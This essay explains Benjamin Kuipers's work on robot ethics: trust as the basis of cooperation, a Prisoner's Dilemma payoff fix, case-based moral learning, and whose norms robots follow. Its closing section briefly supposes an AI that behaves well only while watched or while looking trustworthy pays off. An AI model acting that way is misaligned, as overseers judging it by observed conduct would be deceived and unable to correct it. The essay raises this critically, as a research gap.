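According to Kuipers's University of Michigan biography, the 1984 and 1986 papers were among the 25 most-cited papers in the first fifty volumes of *Artificial Intelligence*, the leading journal in the field. The journal published his retrospectives on them in 1993. The ranking is strong evidence that the papers were influential in the early years, when de Kleer, Forbus and others were developing their own methods for qualitative reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much researchers have used QSIM since then.

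## Why did he turn to ethics, and what does he say about trust?

Kuipers turned to ethics because he had assumed in his earlier work that only one agent was making decisions. He came to see ethics as the knowledge people use when several agents act in the same world. He thinks that people learn from their society's ethics to be trustworthy, so they can trust each other and cooperate, and that this cooperation produces the resources the society needs to survive. He concludes that robots and other AI systems will also have to earn trust to act among people.

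He made the argument in three papers. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) focuses on robot design, *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) is the fullest account of how trust supports a society, and *AI and Society* (Kuipers, 2023) is a short version for computer scientists.

### Robotics and ethics at Michigan

From 2011 to 2020 Kuipers played a leading role in setting up Michigan's Robotics Institute, which later became the Robotics Department, according to the University of Michigan's retirement memoir. In 2020 he introduced a course called Ethics for AI and Robotics.

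On the University of Michigan (2022) course page, Kuipers separates two questions. The first is how people should use and regulate AI, a question they also face with nuclear power and genetic engineering. The second is what kind of ethical knowledge an AI system needs, which is specific to AI because the system makes its own decisions about how to act.

In 2022 Kuipers organised Michigan's Tanner Lecture, part of an international series on human values. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, gave the lecture on 2 November, according to Michigan Engineering's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Values, U-M Obert C. Tanner Lecture* (2022). Kuipers moderated, and the next day he led a panel with the philosopher Peter Railton, the psychologist Richard Lewis and the computer scientist Rada Mihalcea.

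He was still preparing the course in January 2026, more than a year and a half after he retired. *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (Kuipers, 2026) lists readings for 27 lectures, on subjects from self-driving cars to surveillance and economic inequality. He tells students there is "little consensus (yet)" about the right questions in AI ethics or the answers.

### From one agent to several

Kuipers told Mackenzie that his work on the physical world had involved "only one active decision-making agent". The TOUR model, for example, had a single traveller. When he asked how to make decisions in a world with other intelligent agents, he realised that this was what ethics was about.

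Kuipers saw his work on ethics as a continuation of his earlier research. His slides for a talk, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, list two kinds of commonsense knowledge. The first is about the physical world, including space and continuous change, and the second is about the social world, including other people's beliefs and goals, morality, and trust. As with space, he wanted to know how to represent social knowledge and how an agent could acquire it.

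### How ethics helps a society survive

The argument starts with cooperation, which can produce more than people would get working separately. For example, a tribe that can build whale boats may catch more meat than it can eat before the meat spoils. It can give the surplus to hungry neighbours, who promise to share when they have a better hunt. Both tribes gain, because the meat is worth much more to the neighbours.

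The neighbours might break their promise, so the first tribe has to trust them. *Trust and Cooperation* uses a definition from management research, in which trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to them because you expect them to behave well. If the neighbours cheat, the tribe will be less willing to share next time. Trust is therefore beneficial only when the other side is trustworthy.

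Kuipers describes ethics as knowledge shared by the members of a society, including how to be trustworthy and how to recognise trustworthy people. They pass it on by teaching and imitation, which introduce variations. Beliefs that encourage trust help a society gain resources, so those beliefs are more likely to last. He regards this as cultural evolution, a process like natural selection but much faster than genetic change.

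Kuipers also draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose group gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The apes and the children did about equally well on space, objects and causality, but the children did much better on social understanding and cooperation. This supports the idea that humans are unusually good at cooperating, though it doesn't show that ethics evolved to help them cooperate.

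People also have to trust strangers. Kuipers notes that before the early twentieth century, people could drive anywhere on the road. A norm of driving on one side makes travel faster and safer for everyone. Such norms also simplify planning, because a driver at a green light doesn't need a plan for every car that might run a red light. Much of Kuipers's earlier work was also about how people manage in a world too complex to describe fully.

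People would be vulnerable to a self-driving car or a robot carer, which would depend on these norms too. Kuipers therefore wants designers to build robots that follow a society's norms and earn trust by doing so consistently. He doesn't think a robot has to be capable of taking moral responsibility.

In a 2005 book, Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argued that people often cooperate without trust. They defined trust more narrowly than Kuipers does, as the belief that another person has taken your interests as partly their own. Kuipers replies that cooperation does require trust in his broader sense. They disagree mostly about the definition, since neither side thinks that drivers who stop at red lights have taken on each other's interests. Kuipers accepts that a credible threat of punishment can produce cooperation without trust, but he cites legal scholars who think voluntary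 compliance matters more than penalties.

Kuipers claims only that supporting trust is one function of ethics, and he agrees with those who doubt that ethics is only about cooperation. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues examined records of 60 societies and found that people almost always regarded cooperative behaviour as good. They concluded that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Critics cited moral rules about matters such as sex and disgust as counterexamples.

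He stretches the idea of trust a long way. He explains care for disabled people, for example, by the trust it creates. Hunters take more risks if they know the community will look after them when they can't contribute. That may be true, but with enough ingenuity one could connect almost any duty to trust this way, which makes the theory hard to refute.

### Two prisoners

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a famous problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The police hold Ann and Tom, partners in crime, in separate rooms. Each can stay silent or confess and testify against the other. Mackenzie gives these sentences:

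| | Tom stays silent | Tom confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays silent** | 1 year each | Ann 5 years, Tom none |
| **Ann confesses** | Ann none, Tom 5 years | 3 years each |

If Tom stays silent, Ann goes free if she confesses and serves a year if she doesn't. If Tom confesses, she serves three years if she confesses and five if she doesn't. Confessing is better for her in both cases. Tom's position is the same, so they both confess and serve three years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

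Kuipers disagrees with the many people who see this as an unavoidable conflict between what is good for each person and what is good for the group. "It is the model that is wrong, not the math," he told Mackenzie. The reasoning is correct if years in jail are all that matter. But the table leaves out that someone who betrays a partner loses that partner's trust and gets fewer offers of cooperation later.

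Mackenzie presents the dilemma as a failure of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers separates utilitarianism from game theory. Each player in a game normally maximises their own utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them, while a utilitarian counts everyone's. A utilitarian Ann would therefore add the two prison sentences together. Her silence cuts the total from five years to two if Tom stays silent, and from six to five if he confesses. She would stay silent either way, so the dilemma is a problem for self-interest and not for utilitarianism.

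### Can better payoffs solve the problem?

Kuipers's own solution adds trustworthiness to the payoffs. He adds one point for staying silent and subtracts one for confessing, with each year in jail counting as minus one. In his version, the betrayed prisoner gets four years instead of five. If Tom stays silent, Ann scores 0 for silence and −1 for confessing. If Tom confesses, she scores −3 for silence and −4 for confessing. Silence is best in both cases, so two players who each maximise their own utility will cooperate.

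With Mackenzie's five-year sentence, the same bonus isn't quite enough. If Tom confesses, Ann scores −4 whether she confesses or stays silent, so she has no reason to prefer silence. A larger bonus would fix this, but the result would then depend on a number someone has to choose. Kuipers admitted in 2023 that his solution is not robust to the choice of these values.

A bigger problem is that the new payoffs don't really involve trust. Once the bonus is large enough, Ann should stay silent even if she is certain that Tom will betray her. Kuipers's definition of trust requires her to expect something good from Tom, but here she only needs to value being trustworthy.

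A game theorist might also object that utility should include everything a player cares about, so a prisoner who values loyalty was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kuipers says that "this is exactly the point". He accepts that a utility function can in principle represent very sophisticated preferences, but objects that in practice people usually write down a simple selfish measure and rely on the answer. He therefore disagrees with the game theorist less than his criticism of utility maximisation suggests. In 2018 he listed as an open problem how to find a measure that takes account of trust and is still quick enough for a robot to use.

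Another way to get cooperation is to have the players meet repeatedly. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments of the repeated game, and a simple strategy called TIT-FOR-TAT won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Betrayal brings quick punishment, so selfish players have a reason to cooperate.

Kuipers considers such results fragile, partly because they can change when the game has a known end. In the tenth of ten rounds, there is no future cooperation to protect, so a selfish player confesses. Both players can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. He also objects that these models assume the same game every time and require implausible amounts of memory and reasoning. His objection about memory is weak for TIT-FOR-TAT, which has to remember only one move.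 But real partners face different situations from day to day, and a robot can't assume that it will meet the same person again.

### Rules, virtues and consequences

Kuipers treats the three main theories of ethics as partial accounts of one subject. He compares them to the blind men in the poem who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. He also matches each theory with a way for an AI program to represent knowledge, the subject he has studied throughout his career.

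Deontology, the ethics of duty, fits rules and constraints. A program can apply these quickly and explain them easily, but rules have exceptions and need to be justified. Virtue ethics holds that people become good through practice, as a carpenter learns a trade. It fits case-based reasoning, in which a program stores past situations and adapts what worked. Utilitarianism fits the calculation of expected utility, which is often too slow for an urgent choice. In medicine, analysts may have to list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and interview the patient before they can calculate expected utility.

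Kuipers proposed combining all three. The robot would store cases, each with a situation, an action, its result and a judgement of whether that was good or bad. If it saw two people in conflict, it might recall one case in which a fight ended in a killing, a bad result, and another in which an argument ended in agreement, a good one. It would avoid the first action and try to move the situation towards the second. Later, when it had time, it could examine the consequences and store a new case. From many similar cases it could eventually extract a rule, such as a prohibition on killing.

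This was a sketch, and Kuipers listed many open problems with it. One is how a robot could learn a concept that a moral judgement may depend on, such as self-defence. He had raised much the same problem as a student when he asked Winston where the slots in a frame come from. Mackenzie adds that people would have to label the cases and might not agree, since it is much harder to say whether an action was right than whether a photograph shows a cat.

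### What a model leaves out

Kuipers accepts that all reasoning about the world uses simplified models, but he worries about what he calls unknown unknowns, important factors that a model leaves out without its user knowing. You can ignore air resistance when predicting a jump from a garage roof, but if you ignore it for a jump from an airplane, you won't see why a parachute helps.

He makes a similar criticism of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill. The car is going too fast to stop and must hit either pedestrians or a barrier, which would kill its passengers. Kuipers says this model of the problem begins too late. A good driver slows down when the road narrows, before anyone is in danger, just as learners are taught to slow down when a ball rolls into the street. He grants that a car could still face this choice, but says it would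 then have no good answer. This is sensible advice for designers, but a car that can't avoid the choice will still act in a way that someone programmed or trained it to.

A model that leaves out trust is also dangerous because it can recommend exploiting people who cooperate. The victims become less willing to trust, and if many people and organisations follow such advice, cooperation declines across the society, leaving fewer resources to deal with a crisis. Kuipers applies this to companies as well as computers. He criticises the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that firms should pursue only profit, comparing this to counting only years in jail.

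In *Trust and Cooperation* he warns that this process could threaten a whole society. His main example is climate change, since reducing the damage will require nations to cooperate and accept that some may cheat. He was less concerned about superintelligent AI than about putting a system of less than human intelligence in control of something like nuclear weapons.

The evidence for the wider warning is thin. Kuipers cites histories of societies that collapsed, but he attributes their collapse to factors such as overpopulation and ecological disaster, and he notes that scholars dispute how sudden it was. He doesn't measure how much models of selfish decision-making have reduced trust, or separate their effect from that of other causes. A society with little trust would plausibly handle a crisis badly, but it is much less clear that bad models of decision-making are a major reason trust declines.

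### Whose norms?

Norms differ between societies, and some are unjust. A robot that followed the norms of a segregated town would help enforce segregation, and most of the town's white residents might find it trustworthy. In 2018 Kuipers acknowledged that robots would have to behave differently in different societies, but called this "outside the scope" of his article.

In 2022 Kuipers wrote that norms of dress, speech and manners help people recognise members of their own group, which encourages trust within the group but also discrimination and racism against outsiders. He added in 2023 that a strong and cooperative society may still treat others badly. People also belong to several societies at once, such as a family, a profession and a nation, and have to choose which norms to follow when they conflict.

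His reply is that ethics changes. People explain their decisions to each other, some change their minds, and eventually a society's shared view can shift quickly. This explains how norms might improve, but they could get worse in the same way. None of the three papers gives a standard for deciding which norms a robot should refuse to follow. Cooperation alone can't be that standard, because people can cooperate very well to oppress others.

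### Looking trustworthy

Kuipers wants robots to earn trust through their conduct, and self-driving cars are his main example. They could show that they obey traffic laws, signal their intentions and give way when they should. If many cars share the same ethical knowledge, one car's behaviour is evidence about the others, so people could learn quickly whether to trust them all. But a fault that appears only in rare situations could exist in every car, and ordinary driving might never reveal it. An AI system might also behave well only while it has something to gain from looking trustworthy.

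Kuipers recognizes that people can trust machines too much. He cites an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which people followed a robot's advice in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning. He also warns against too little trust. A society that refuses to use health data, for example, could suffer badly in an epidemic. He advises people to trust when they have good reason to, and to keep watching for problems.

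In 2023 Kuipers thought that trusting an AI, like trusting a rope, still meant expecting it to perform reliably. He expected that as AI systems became more sophisticated, people would judge them more as they judge each other, by looking for ability, benevolence and integrity in their reputation and behaviour. But a capable agent, unlike a rope, could behave well because it knows that people are watching. Reputation and observed behaviour are weak evidence against that kind of deception, and Kuipers doesn't explain in these papers how to detect it. His 2026 course includes a lecture on whether AI can be aligned with human values, for which he assigns a survey of alignment research and a paper that compares the problem to writing incomplete contracts.
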